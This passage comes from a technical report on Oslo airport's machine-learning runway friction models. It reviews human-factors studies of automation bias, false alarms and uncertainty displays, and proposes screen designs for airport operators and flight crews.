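| Model | 0.12, with a 90% interval of 0.065 to 0.174 | – |
| Braking grade | Medium | The interval, and whether 0.12 is near a boundary |
| Runway report | Code 3 for each third | The chance that braking is worse than medium |
| Cockpit computer | A single code | Any differences along the runway |
| Cockpit display | Remaining runway in feet | Any sign that the code was uncertain |

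Most of the information loss happens at the airport, when staff turn the prediction into a code. Staff don't report the classification model's probability, because the runway report has no field for it. Later stages make the result look more precise again. At Midway, for example, the computer turned the vague word "poor" into a margin of 40 feet.

The 15% margin is the same whether the code comes from a fresh inspection or a two-hour-old report, and however wide the model's interval is, so it does not replace the lost information.

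In the example with the 7,000-foot runway, the crew would see only that the runway was long enough, not the chance that it was too slippery. If Boeing's distances for medium and poor braking correspond to friction coefficients of 0.10 and 0.05, the aircraft needs a coefficient of at least 0.071 to stop in time. Given a prediction of 0.12 and the Oslo model's typical error, there is about a 7% chance that the coefficient is below 0.071, assuming a friction-limited landing.

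The same prediction would be much less worrying on a 9,000-foot runway, where the aircraft could stop even with a coefficient of 0.05. The airport cannot make this judgment for every flight, because it does not know each aircraft's weight, speed and planned braking. The crew knows these but does not know how uncertain the code is. If the report also gave the chance that braking was worse than the published code, a crew that knew the lowest code it could accept would also know how likely the runway was to fall below it.

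## How pilots and operators use, trust and misread advice

A runway condition code comes with no estimate of how likely it is to be wrong, and neither does most other advice in cockpits and control rooms. Researchers have mostly studied how people use such advice by putting them in simulators with an aid that is sometimes wrong. The aid usually helps people when it is right, but when it is wrong, they often do worse than people who have no aid.

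### Status displays and command displays

A status display shows the problem, such as a friction estimate of 0.08, and leaves the choice of action to the user. A command display recommends an action, such as "sweep now".

Sarter and Schroeder compared status and command displays in an experiment on aircraft icing, which Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) describe in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*. Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 instrument approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking of an iced aircraft. Ice formed on the wings in eight approaches and on the tailplane in another eight, and four had no ice. The researchers randomly assigned each pilot to fly with no aid, a status display showing the location of the ice, or a command display showing the recommended response. The displayed information was correct 70% of the time.

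Pilots need to know whether the wing or the tailplane has stalled because the two recoveries are nearly opposite. A pilot recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose, but in a tailplane stall the nose drops by itself and the pilot has to pull it up. A pilot who mistakes one for the other can therefore make the stall worse.

| Information from the aid | Stall rate |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Accurate | 18% |
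| Inaccurate | 89% |

Accurate information prevented about two fifths of the stalls, but inaccurate information tripled the stall rate. If these rates apply to all the approaches, an aid that is right 70% of the time leads to a stall in 39% of them (0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89%), which is worse than having no aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time just to match the stall rate without one. This holds only if pilots would follow a more reliable aid just as often. They would probably follow it more often, so each remaining mistake could be more likely to cause a stall.

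With either display, pilots given wrong information did worse than unaided pilots. Wrong commands did more harm than wrong status information, probably because a pilot with a status display still has to choose a response and may then notice that the aircraft is not behaving as the display indicates. The harm was also greater in unfamiliar icing. Bragg and colleagues do not give separate stall rates for the two displays, so the size of the difference between them is unclear.

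They recommend command displays for problems that need an immediate response, even if the response is sometimes wrong. They prefer status displays when a wrong action would have very serious consequences or when there is time to think. By that standard, airport staff should usually have a status display, because they have minutes or hours to decide on runway treatment. A pilot on a short, icy runway has seconds, so the command displays in overrun warning systems are suitable.

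An airport's procedures can turn a status into a command. Oslo's proposed screen shows a status, but if the airport required crews to sweep the runway after every warning, they would have to treat each warning as a command.

Status displays can also help before a hazard becomes urgent. *Pilot information requirements for improved in-flight icing decisions* describes a web experiment in which 230 pilots chose routes in four flight scenarios. All the graphical icing displays led to better choices than the existing text reports, and those with a vertical view helped more. But the pilots did not have to fly an aircraft while choosing.

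### Following an aid against the evidence

Automation bias leads to two types of error. In an omission error, people overlook a problem because the aid has not reported it. For example, airport staff might leave an icy runway uninspected because the model gave no warning. In a commission error, people follow a wrong instruction although other evidence contradicts it. Staff might close a runway because the model predicted it was slippery, even though they could see it was bare and dry.

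In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested whether an automated aid causes omission errors or whether people would overlook the same problems without it. Eighty students did eight computer sessions of just over eight minutes each. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and named the correct response.

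The experimenter told participants the gauges and the map were always right, but the aid was not always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 12 events where the aid was wrong | 5.64 | 11.83 |
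| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it, so the aid caused most of the omissions. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Yet they underestimated its accuracy, believing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were. Asking staff whether they trust a runway model may therefore reveal little about how often they will follow its mistakes.

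The aid was still useful overall. It increased correct responses by about 0.13 per event when it was right and reduced them by about 0.52 per event when it was wrong. At those rates, it would break even if it were right about 80% of the time, close to the 83% for the icing aid. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, cite earlier research that puts the limit at around 75%. Below that, people may keep depending on an aid even though they would do better to ignore it.

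These percentages do not apply directly to runways, because slippery landings are rare. A system that never gave a warning would be useless, but it would be right for 97% of the landings at Oslo.

Skitka considers two explanations for commission errors. People may act on an instruction before they look at anything else, or they may look at the other evidence and give it too little weight. At an airport, a rule that inspectors must look at the runway could help with the first problem, but not with the second, where an inspector sees a bare runway and still believes the model.

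Automation bias also weakens a second check. If Oslo's model and an inspector made independent errors, a landing would have a 55% chance of being slippery after both had warned, compared with 14% after the model's warning alone. But suppose inspectors simply repeat the model's warning 65% of the time, the rate at which Skitka's students followed wrong instructions. They would then confirm 92% of the correct warnings and 69% of the false ones, and the chance of a slippery landing after both had warned would be only 18%.

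### False alarms and misses

People can depend on an alarm in two ways. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means getting on with other work while it is silent. Many false alarms should reduce compliance, because people learn to respond slowly or not at all (the cry-wolf effect). Many misses should reduce reliance, because people start checking for problems themselves.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether the two effects are separate. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while checking a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for values outside a permitted range that changed on every trial. Each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge went out of range in half of them.

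The experiment had four groups of eight students. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. The other two had alarms that were wrong in 32 of the 80 trials. One group's errors were all false alarms, and the other's were all misses. The experimenters told these two groups which type of error to expect.

The researchers measured how well the students detected problems with

*d*′ = *z*(share of problems reported) − *z*(share of normal trials reported as problems)

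where *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. A score of 0 means guessing. If someone makes both types of error equally often, a score of 2 corresponds to 84% correct answers and a score of 3 to 93%.

| Alarm | Share of alarms that were right | Problems the alarm missed | Students' *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0 of 40 | 3.20 |
| Many false alarms | 56% | 0 of 40 | 2.04 |
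| Many misses | 100% | 32 of 40 | 2.61 |

The students with many false alarms did worst, even compared with those who had no alarm. They accepted 93% of the true alarms but also 35% of the false ones, even though they knew the alarm often went off for no reason.

The false alarms also reduced reliance. This alarm never missed a problem, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent. But their joystick control was worse than that of the students with a perfect alarm, even in trials where no alarm sounded, probably because they no longer trusted the alarm and were checking the gauge anyway. If runway staff reacted the same way, false warnings would take up their time even when there was no warning to check.

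In Dixon's study, the students whose alarm missed problems caught 95% of the ones it missed, while Skitka's students caught only 59% of the events their aid missed. The tasks were different, but Dixon's alarm also missed four out of five problems, and the students knew it would, while Skitka's aid missed six events out of 100. People seem to compensate much better for an aid that misses most problems than for one that misses a few.

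Oslo's classification model missed 8% of slippery landings, or about 42 each winter in the researchers' data. These misses are spread over many shifts, so any one supervisor may see too few to learn when the model is likely to miss a slippery runway.

Wickens and Colcombe found that false alarms can be less harmful. They gave student pilots a joystick task and a map of nearby aircraft with a collision alert. The alert was wrong in 20 of 80 encounters in both experiments. It made ten false alarms and ten misses for the first 12 pilots, and 16 false alarms and four misses for another 12.

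Pilots whose alert gave more false alarms detected conflicts much better, with a *d*′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89 for the other group. Their joystick errors were 11% smaller, probably because they did not need to watch the map as closely while the alert was silent. In some conditions they took about a second longer to respond, a mild cry-wolf effect. The researchers think this delay may have helped, since a conflict becomes easier to judge as the aircraft get closer. They could not fully explain the better detection, and part of it may come from differences between the two groups of pilots.

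The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Wickens and Colcombe's second group had a traffic alert that was right 72% of the time it sounded, compared with 56% for Dixon's false-alarm group. The traffic alert's extra false alarms also came with a drop in misses from ten to four. Wickens and Colcombe support low thresholds but warn against applying their result to systems where fewer than half of the alerts are right. Only about one in seven of the Oslo model's warnings is correct, which is well outside the range they tested.

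### Controllers who live with false alerts

Air traffic controllers have worked with unreliable alerts for years, so their behavior is better evidence of long-term habits than a short laboratory experiment. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, studied 495 alerts from live operations warning that two aircraft might come too close. They used radar tracks to determine whether each alert was true and whether the controllers changed an aircraft's path.

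Of the alerts, 45% were false, and the rate varied from 28% to 58%. Controllers in centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that controllers in those centres responded more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They relied on the alerts more for conflicts that were hard to picture from the tracks. The conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), adds that aircraft came too close no more often where false alerts were more common.

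This is more reassuring for runway inspectors, who can also look at the hazard for themselves and may act before a warning, than for a supervisor who sees only the model's screen. The comparison covers only five facilities, so the correlation between false alerts and slow responses would have to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant. The comparison could therefore have missed a moderate cry-wolf effect.

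Some controllers get far worse alerts. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, examined 315 conflict alerts from a West African control system over 11 months, and experts judged 313 of them false. With only two true alerts, it would be practically impossible to tell from the records whether the controllers had stopped responding to true ones. An airport would have the same difficulty if its model warned very often and dangerous conditions were rare.

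### Old weather images that look current

Advice that was correct when it was produced can be misleading by the time someone reads it. Many private pilots in the United States avoid storms using images from NEXRAD, the national network of weather radars. *Effects of Probabilistic Flight-Route Risk Estimates for Enhanced Decisions (FRREED)* (Parmar, 2020) explains that an image takes five to seven minutes to reach the cockpit after the service provider sends it, then stays on the screen for another five to seven minutes until the next one arrives. Pilots typically treat the image as current, though it may show weather from 14 minutes ago.

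A storm moving at 40 knots covers about 9 nautical miles in 14 minutes. American guidance is to stay at least 20 nautical miles from hazardous weather. If the storm is moving towards the aircraft, a pilot who keeps exactly that distance on the screen could be only 11 nautical miles from it.

More detailed weather images do not necessarily improve pilots' decisions. Parmar describes an experiment by Beringer and Ball in which pilots with high-resolution radar images looked at them for longer than pilots with coarser ones, and were more likely to continue into worsening weather because they believed they could find a way around or between the storms. Of all the pilots in the experiment, 53% failed to keep the recommended distance. A sharper image shows more clearly where the storm was, but it is no more recent. Parmar also cites a comparison by Yuchnovicz and colleagues in which NEXRAD images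 increased pilots' workload without improving their decisions over conventional weather information.

Runway conditions can change just as fast, as the snowfall at LaGuardia in 2015 showed. A runway model could make old information look new, because it combines current weather with a runway report that may be hours old. The old report probably has little effect on the average prediction, because the Oslo models did almost as well without the reports. But if the screen refreshes every minute, a supervisor might think someone had recently checked the surface when nobody had inspected it since the morning.

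Pilots sometimes stick to their plan even when they receive timely information. In simulator research by Muthard and Wickens, which Parmar also summarizes, pilots failed to change their route in about a third of the cases where a hazard appeared. Those who monitored their surroundings poorly were the most likely to carry on. Similarly, a crew that has planned a landing based on a code of 3 may continue after hearing a 2, as the Midway crew did after a mixed braking report.

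### Airport staff and runway models

No published experiment appears to have tested how inspectors, supervisors or pilots respond to advice from a runway-condition model. The closest evidence comes from the routine use of IRIS in Norway, where inspectors can compare their own grade with the runway model's.

In the Oslo data, the inspectors' grades were somewhat more accurate than the runway model's. Inspectors who always copied the model would have scored the same as the model, so they must have used other evidence at least some of the time. That is encouraging, but better average accuracy doesn't rule out bias. Inspectors might judge most surfaces well by themselves and still follow the model in the confusing cases, where it is most likely to be wrong.

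Avinor could look for this in its records by taking the landings where the runway model was wrong and comparing the inspectors' errors before and after they could see its grades. If their errors matched the model's more often afterwards, the inspectors had probably begun to follow it. The comparison would have to allow for changes in training and reporting rules over the same years.

The records would be less useful for studying compliance with warnings. A ground crew that does not respond to an IRIS alert may have ignored it, or may have looked out of the window and seen a dry runway. Researchers could tell the two apart only if staff noted why they took no action.

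### Training and accountability

In a further experiment, Skitka tested several ways to reduce automation bias. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs on the same tasks as before. All had the aid, which again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Half also saw the word "Verify" with each instruction.

Each student received one of three types of training. The first group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map. The second group learned that they had to check them. The third group learned this too, and also heard about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

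| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Students could check | 3.84 |
| Students had to check | 3.31 |
| Students had to check and learned about the errors | 2.59 |

Only the training about the errors made a statistically significant difference. It cut commission errors by about a third compared with the basic training, but these students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Noticing that an instruction is missing is harder than remembering to check one, and no type of training reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

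Neither the on-screen reminder nor a second person had a measurable effect. In the pairs, one student used the joystick and pressed the buttons, while the other helped watch the display and solved multiplication problems. A parallel NASA study with professional crews also found automation bias in pairs, but it did not test pilots working alone for comparison. An airport should therefore not assume that two supervisors watching the same screen will catch the model's mistakes. Sending one of them to look at the runway is more likely to help, if that person does not already know the model's answer.

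The students took the test immediately after the training, so the experiment cannot show whether the benefit would last through a winter. Airport staff might forget a classroom lesson by February. They might also learn more from seeing the model make a real mistake, which a short experiment with students cannot reproduce.

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which automated systems sometimes failed or gave wrong information. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other information.

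Similarly, Skitka found that students in the first experiment who felt the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Neither result shows that a stronger sense of responsibility would prevent errors. Careful people may both feel more responsible and check more often. The students also filled in the questionnaire at the end, so those who had relied on the aid may have said that it had taken over the responsibility.

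Formal accountability would probably add little for runways, because airport operators and captains are already responsible for their decisions. An airport could instead have inspectors record their own grade before they see the model's. This is practical, because inspectors in the early IRIS trial worked without seeing the model's results. Recording the inspector's grade first would keep the two grades more independent, and any difference between them would give staff a reason to look again. Researchers would still need to test whether inspectors stick to their first grade when the model's grade differs, and whether the extra step takes too long in heavy snow.

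### How well the results apply to runways

The most dependable finding is that people follow wrong advice and do worse than they would with no advice. Commercial pilots did this with an icing aid, and students did it in a simple computer task even though they had accurate gauges in front of them. Runway staff can see snow and ice but have no accurate gauge for the friction coefficient, so they may find the model's mistakes harder to recognize.

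The exact numbers are much less dependable. The icing experiment had about nine pilots per group, and Dixon and colleagues had eight students per group, so a few unusually careful or careless people could noticeably change the results. In Dixon's study, joystick errors were a third larger with many false alarms than with many misses, but with so few students the difference was not statistically significant.

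Problems were also far more frequent in the simulators than slippery landings were at Oslo. Skitka's students had an event to deal with every 40 seconds, and Dixon's had a real problem in half of their trials. Frequent problems keep people alert and quickly show them how an aid fails, so omission errors could be more common at an airport than in these experiments. But airport staff, unlike the students, face real consequences, and they can talk to each other, ask a pilot about the braking and drive out to the runway.

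The researchers chose how often the aids would be wrong, and in some cases told participants what kind of error to expect. A real model's reliability varies, so it may be right for weeks of dry weather and then wrong several times in one unusual storm. Staff who had learned to trust it in the dry weeks would be poorly prepared for those errors, and could not foresee them from an overall figure such as "94% reliable".

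The cockpit experiments also used scripted advice or simple alerts, not predictions from a trained machine learning model, so they are only indirect evidence about reliance on AI. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a policy report from CSET at Georgetown University, describes automation bias as a continuing problem with AI systems and says it has already caused harm, from false legal accusations to deaths. In both settings, the user sees a recommendation and has to decide whether to check it. But a pilot can learn to recognize when an icing aid confuses the wing with the tail, while a model with 151 inputs can fail in combinations of weather that no one at the airport has seen before.

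## Showing uncertainty on the screen

Staff can better judge when to check a model's prediction if they can see how uncertain it is. The screen that Midtfjord and colleagues propose for Oslo shows a percentage, but that percentage is not the chance that the runway is slippery.

### The proposed Oslo screen

The screen is for airport operators, and each of Oslo's two runways has its own version. It has six modules. The example shows the west runway at 22:23 on 8 February 2018.

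| Module | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Runway conditions | Classification model | Slippery |
| 2. Probability of slippery conditions | Classification model, rescaled | 60% |
| 3. Slippery scenario | Scenario model | Snow |
| 4. Braking action | Regression model | 3, medium |
| 5. What makes it more slippery | SHAP values | Dry snow on ice, 8 mm deep; absolute air temperature 0.2 °C; visibility 1,700 m; precipitation 0.8 mm/h |
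| 6. What makes it less slippery | SHAP values | Dew point −11 °C (12h); air temperature −9 °C (12h) |

The screen shows the braking grade without a range, although the earlier calculation gives almost a 50% chance that the actual grade is not medium. The scale on the screen starts at 1, for poor, so it cannot show nil braking, the grade that matters most for closing a runway.

Modules 5 and 6 each list up to five reasons. These explain the regression model's estimate if the probability in module 2 is above 50%, and the classification model's if it is below, so a small change in the probability can replace the whole list. A wind along the runway can have opposite effects in the two models, so if the probability rose from 49% to 51%, wind could move from "more slippery" to "less slippery" although the weather had hardly changed.

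The models use the absolute value of the temperature, so staff cannot tell from 0.2 °C whether the air is just above or just below freezing.

The dew point is also easy to misread because "12h" appears to mark a reading from 12 hours earlier. The air was then at −9 °C, two degrees above the dew point, and Norwegian accident investigators considered a gap of up to three degrees a sign of a slippery runway. The dew point still counts as reassuring in the example because it is far below the air temperature. The example does not show the current dew point, so staff cannot tell how large the gap is now.

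### What the 60% means

The rescaling displays the average of 2.47% as 50%, which puts the warning threshold in the middle of the scale, where most people would expect it. The paper does not give the formula, but the 3.7% and 22% calculated earlier correspond to two simple possible formulas.

One is to multiply all odds by the same number, 97.53/2.47, or about 39.5. If *q* is the percentage on the screen, written as a fraction, the original probability is

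*p* = *q*/[*q* + 39.5(1 − *q*)]

The other is to stretch the range above the average evenly, so that 2.47% to 100% fills the upper half of the scale:

*p* = 0.0247 + 0.9753 × (*q* − 0.5)/0.5

| On the screen | Original probability if the odds were multiplied | Original probability if the range was stretched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 60% | 3.7% | 22% |
| 80% | 9.2% | 61% |
| 90% | 19% | 80% |

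The choice of formula could change what the airport does. With the invented costs used earlier, inspecting the runway was worthwhile above a probability of 1%, and treating it above 5%. A probability of 3.7% would justify only an inspection, while 22% would also justify treatment.

Rescaling addresses a real problem, because staff might dismiss a probability of 3.7% as negligible even though it is above the warning threshold. A safer solution is to show the original probability next to the average, as in "3.7%, winter average 2.5%", so that staff know the risk is about one and a half times the usual level.

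### Confidence that changes with the situation

Pilots can benefit from seeing a decision aid's current confidence. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural-network aid helped them detect and handle icing. Half of the pilots learned only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

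Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work.

The earlier icing experiment suggests how much pilots could gain from seeing how confident an aid is. With an aid that was right 70% of the time, pilots would stall in about 39% of approaches. If they knew exactly when the aid was wrong, ignored it then, and stalled as often as pilots without an aid (30%), the rate would fall to 0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 30%, or about 22%, where 18% is the stall rate when the aid is right. A real confidence display would reduce stalls by less, because the aid can be confident and wrong.

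If the interval around the Oslo friction estimate is based on the model's overall error of 0.0332, it has the same width in all weather. It then gives staff little more than the overall reliability that McGuirl and Sarter's less successful group received. To be more useful, the interval would have to widen in weather that is rare in the training data or when a sensor fails.

Confidence figures can also lead people to accept more false alarms. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss had 41 students look for military targets in simulated radar images, each visible for one second. An aid then showed 75%, 50% or 25% confidence that the image contained a target. The figures were accurate, so three quarters of the images with 75% confidence contained one.

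The table shows the results for clear images, with 24 images at each level. The error counts follow from the published averages.

| Confidence shown | Images without a target | Share of these reported as targets | Students' errors, including misses | Errors if students always gave the likelier answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6 | 63% | 7.2 | 6 |
| 50% | 12 | 40% | 9.1 | 12 |
| 25% | 18 | 26% | 7.2 | 6 |

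It makes sense to report a doubtful image more often when targets are more common. Spain and Bliss instead regard the rise in false reports from 26% to 63% as a drawback of showing confidence, and compare it to automation bias. But the students would have made fewer errors by always reporting a target when the confidence figure was 75% and never when it was 25%. If both types of error are equally serious, the students gave these figures too little weight.

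The description of the aid also affected students' answers when the images were unclear. Some students were told that the aid was highly advanced, and others that it was obsolete. At 50% confidence, the first group reported a target in 15.7 of 24 images and the second in 12.8, although the aid was the same. An airport should therefore be careful about introducing a runway model as "advanced AI", because staff may give the same percentage more weight.

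### Probabilities, ranges and words

Road salting is the closest everyday task to runway treatment that researchers have used to test uncertainty displays. In LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, participants received a forecast of the overnight low temperature and advice from a decision aid, then chose between paying for salt and risking icy roads. Adding a probability to the forecast improved their decisions and made them more likely to follow the advice. A small reduction in false alarms had no significant effect on either.

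The result suggests that an airport might gain more by showing the probability behind each warning than by slightly reducing false warnings. However, the participants did not have to worry about traffic, crews or a closed runway. Grounds also points out in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty* that people may differ in how well they can use probabilities, so an average improvement does not guarantee that every supervisor would benefit.

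*Dimensions of uncertainty communication* cites work by Joslyn and LeClerc in which people trusted weather forecasts more when they gave a range instead of a single value. In other subjects, people may find a precise estimate more believable than a wider range that contains it, even though the range is more likely to be right. But people also chose the precise estimate when researchers asked which statement they doubted more. The wording of a questionnaire can therefore affect whether staff seem to trust "0.12" or "0.065 to 0.174" more.

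People can also mistake an uncertainty range for a definite forecast. Joslyn and colleagues found that some people read the ends of a forecast temperature range as the day's high and low. Runway staff could similarly read "poor to medium-good" as meaning that one end of the runway is poor and the other medium to good. The label should therefore make clear that the range describes uncertainty about the whole landing.

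The range should also come from the model's past errors rather than someone's impression. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes software developers who had to estimate a range for how long a task would take. Their ranges were equally wide whether they were supposed to be 50%, 75% or 90% sure. A runway inspector asked for a 90% range might likewise give one no wider than their 50% range.

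Words are quicker to read than numbers but less precise. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* describes variability in how people reason with verbal expressions of uncertainty. If the screen showed "slight risk", one supervisor might think of 2% and another of 10%. With the invented thresholds, the first would only inspect the runway, while the second would also treat it. Terms such as "medium braking" are less of a problem because a table defines them.

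Words can still be useful for doubts that are hard to express as a number. In *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, participants saw a forecast as a plot of dots, with the forecaster's confidence described in words. They made more cautious decisions when the forecaster was less confident. A runway screen could add a note such as "few similar landings in the data" to a range.

### Frequencies and dots

Many people find frequencies easier to understand than percentages. Frequencies also show what a probability refers to, which matters for Oslo because the probabilities from its two models refer to different groups of landings.

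Suppose the original probability in the Oslo example was 3.7%. Under the same assumptions as the earlier calculation, about 45 of every 1,000 landings in such conditions would reach the limit of the friction. About 37 of those would count as slippery, including about four with poor braking or worse. The regression model's percentages apply only to the 45, so a user who saw only "9% chance of poor or worse" might wrongly expect 90 such landings.

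A dot plot shows a distribution as a set of equally likely outcomes. To make one, a program divides the distribution into parts of equal probability and places a dot in the middle of each. The table shows the result for the Oslo friction estimate.

| Braking action | Probability if friction-limited | Dots out of 20 | Dots out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nil | 2% | 0 | 1 |
| Poor | 7% | 2 | 3 |
| Poor to medium | 19% | 4 | 10 |
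| Medium | 54% | 10 | 27 |
| Medium to good | 17% | 4 | 9 |
| Good | 1% | 0 | 0 |

Twenty dots are easier to count than fifty, but each one stands for 5%, so the chance of nil braking is too small to appear. With fifty dots, each stands for 2%, and the chance of nil braking is visible. The screen would need a separate figure for even rarer outcomes.

### Which probability to show

A probability is most useful when it refers to the event that affects the decision. Parmar tested a display that gave the chance of a flight route coming within 20 nautical miles of hazardous weather in the next 45 minutes. Pilots normally have to work this out themselves from a radar image. Participants made better decisions with the probability than with radar alone, and did better still as the estimates became more accurate. The most accurate version was better than forecasters are likely to achieve without major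 technical advances, so pilots could not yet get the results it produced.

The screen could show an airport operator the chance that braking is worse than the published code, and a pilot the chance that the runway is too slippery for that particular landing. Both are more directly useful than the chance that a coefficient is below 0.15.

The web experiment with 230 pilots in *Pilot information requirements for improved in-flight icing decisions* also compared displays with one and several levels of icing severity. Showing the severity mattered less than showing accurately where the ice was. This may not apply to runways, since a pilot can fly around ice but has to use the runway as it is. Still, it is a reason to test whether staff would benefit more from a separate estimate for each third of the runway than from a finer friction scale. The current Oslo models cannot estimate each third separately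 because they learned from a single coefficient per landing.

### Do reasons improve judgment?

Midtfjord and colleagues expect the listed reasons to increase trust, help staff notice faulty sensors and show which treatment would work. They do not report testing the screen with users. More trust is useful only if people still reject wrong predictions.

Suppose staff receive 100 warnings from the Oslo model, of which 14 are right and 86 are false. When the warnings come without reasons, staff act on 80% of the correct ones and 50% of the false ones. Adding reasons makes every warning more convincing, so staff act on 90% of the correct ones and 70% of the false ones. They now respond to one or two more slippery landings but also to 17 more false warnings. In a survey, staff would report more trust in the warnings, although they had become slightly worse at telling correct warnings from false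 ones.

SHAP values could lead people to trust a wrong prediction because they give equally tidy reasons for right predictions and wrong ones. In tests outside aviation, explanations of individual predictions have not always helped people to trust a model only when it was right.

Recent work on choosing an alternate airport leaves the same question open. *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions* (Quintero Guzman, Suchan and Djartov, 2026) compared models that predict which airport a pilot would choose in an emergency. The data came from a survey in which 46 participants ranked three airports in each of 12 scenarios. The scenarios gave the landing distance margin, wind, remaining fuel and other factors for an Airbus A320.

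Two of the models use if–then rules. In the more readable version, a rule applies if every input lies between a lower and an upper limit. An invented example would be "if the landing margin at airport A is at least 500 metres and the crosswind is at most 15 knots, choose A". In the other version, a rule applies if

(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ*A*⁻¹(*x* − *μ*) ≤ 1

where *x* is the new case, *μ* a typical case and *A* a matrix that sets how far the new case may differ from it. This allows a large landing margin to make up for a strong crosswind, but a pilot cannot read the limits directly from the rule.

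| Model | Accuracy | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| Rules with fixed limits | 78% | High |
| Neural network | 82% | Low |
| Rules with the matrix | 86% | Moderate |

These figures probably overstate how well the models would predict real pilots' choices. The researchers recombined the 36 airports from the survey into 7,140 scenarios and used a formula to estimate which airport pilots would prefer in each. The models therefore had to predict the formula's output more than pilots' actual choices. Each airport also appears in 595 scenarios, so a random split puts it in both the training and test data.

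Quintero Guzman and colleagues did not show the rules to pilots, so their study cannot show whether reading them improves decisions. They also treated each airport's landing performance as a known value, although it depends partly on the state of the runway and was one of the most influential inputs. A rule could therefore look clear to a pilot and still recommend an airport because of an outdated runway report.

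Reasons are most likely to help if staff can check them against what they know. If the main reason on the screen is "8 mm of dry snow" and a supervisor knows that crews have just swept the runway, the prediction is probably out of date. "Low visibility" is less useful, because the visibility reading can be correct even when the model is wrong about the friction.

### A screen for the airport operator

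The design below uses the Oslo prediction from 8 February 2018. It assumes an original probability of 3.7% and an air temperature just above freezing. The inspection and sweeping times are invented.

| Part of the screen | Content | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a slippery landing | "37 in 1,000. Winter average: 25 in 1,000" | Evidence from road salting supports showing a probability. The comparison with the average is a judgment. |
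| Trend | The same chance every 15 minutes over the past three hours | Judgment |
| Braking if the landing reaches the friction limit | 50 dots, from nil to good | Judgment, with some support from research on frequencies |
| Current confidence | "Normal" or "Low: few similar landings" | Evidence from McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment. The wording is a judgment. |
| Age of the information | "Inspected 19:40. Swept 20:15. Weather 22:23" | Judgment, based on how pilots misread old radar images |
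| Main reasons | "8 mm dry snow on ice, reported 19:40. Air +0.2 °C" | Judgment |
| Actions to consider | "Inspect" | Cost calculation with the airport's own figures |

The times show a supervisor that the report of 8 mm of snow is older than the last sweeping, so the model may be wrong about the snow. It makes sense to inspect the runway before spreading anything on it.

The design does not give an overall verdict of "slippery", because different actions need different thresholds. It always shows the friction estimate, even when the chance of a slippery landing is low, to avoid the problems of a hard gate. The reasons shown always refer to the same model, so they do not change abruptly when the chance of a slippery landing crosses a certain percentage. Staff could open a second page to see the other model's reasons.

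The trend could also extend into the future, like the forecasts in NCAR's prototype for Minneapolis. The forecast would need a range that widens with time; otherwise, its last hour would look as certain as its first.

Inspectors would still enter their own grade before seeing the screen, except when there is an urgent alert.

### A shorter display for the cockpit

A crew needs less information and has less time. Suppose the same prediction applies to the 7,000-foot runway in the earlier Boeing 737-700 example. The runway has snow on ice, so the initial code is 0, but inspectors have found enough evidence of better grip to raise it to 3. The display could have four lines:

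- **Reported code:** 3, assessed at 22:10
- **Lowest code with the full safety margin:** 3
- **If the code is really 2:** stops 158 feet before the end
- **If the code is really 1:** runs 896 feet past the end

These lines show what the uncertainty means for the landing without giving a probability. If controllers report a 2 during the approach, the crew can see that the landing no longer has the required margin. The second line follows the British guidance on working out this limit in advance. The choice and order of the other lines are matters of judgment, as is the decision to show only four.

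The screen leaves out the probability partly because time is short and partly because the range of possible values is too wide for a crew to act on. By the earlier calculation, about 7% of friction-limited landings with this prediction would have too little friction for the aircraft to stop on the runway. If ordinary landings never take place on a runway that slippery, the chance for any landing is only 4.5% × 7%, or about 0.3%. If runways are that slippery just as often in ordinary landings, the chance is 7%. The true figure is probably somewhere between the two.

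### The case against probabilities under time pressure

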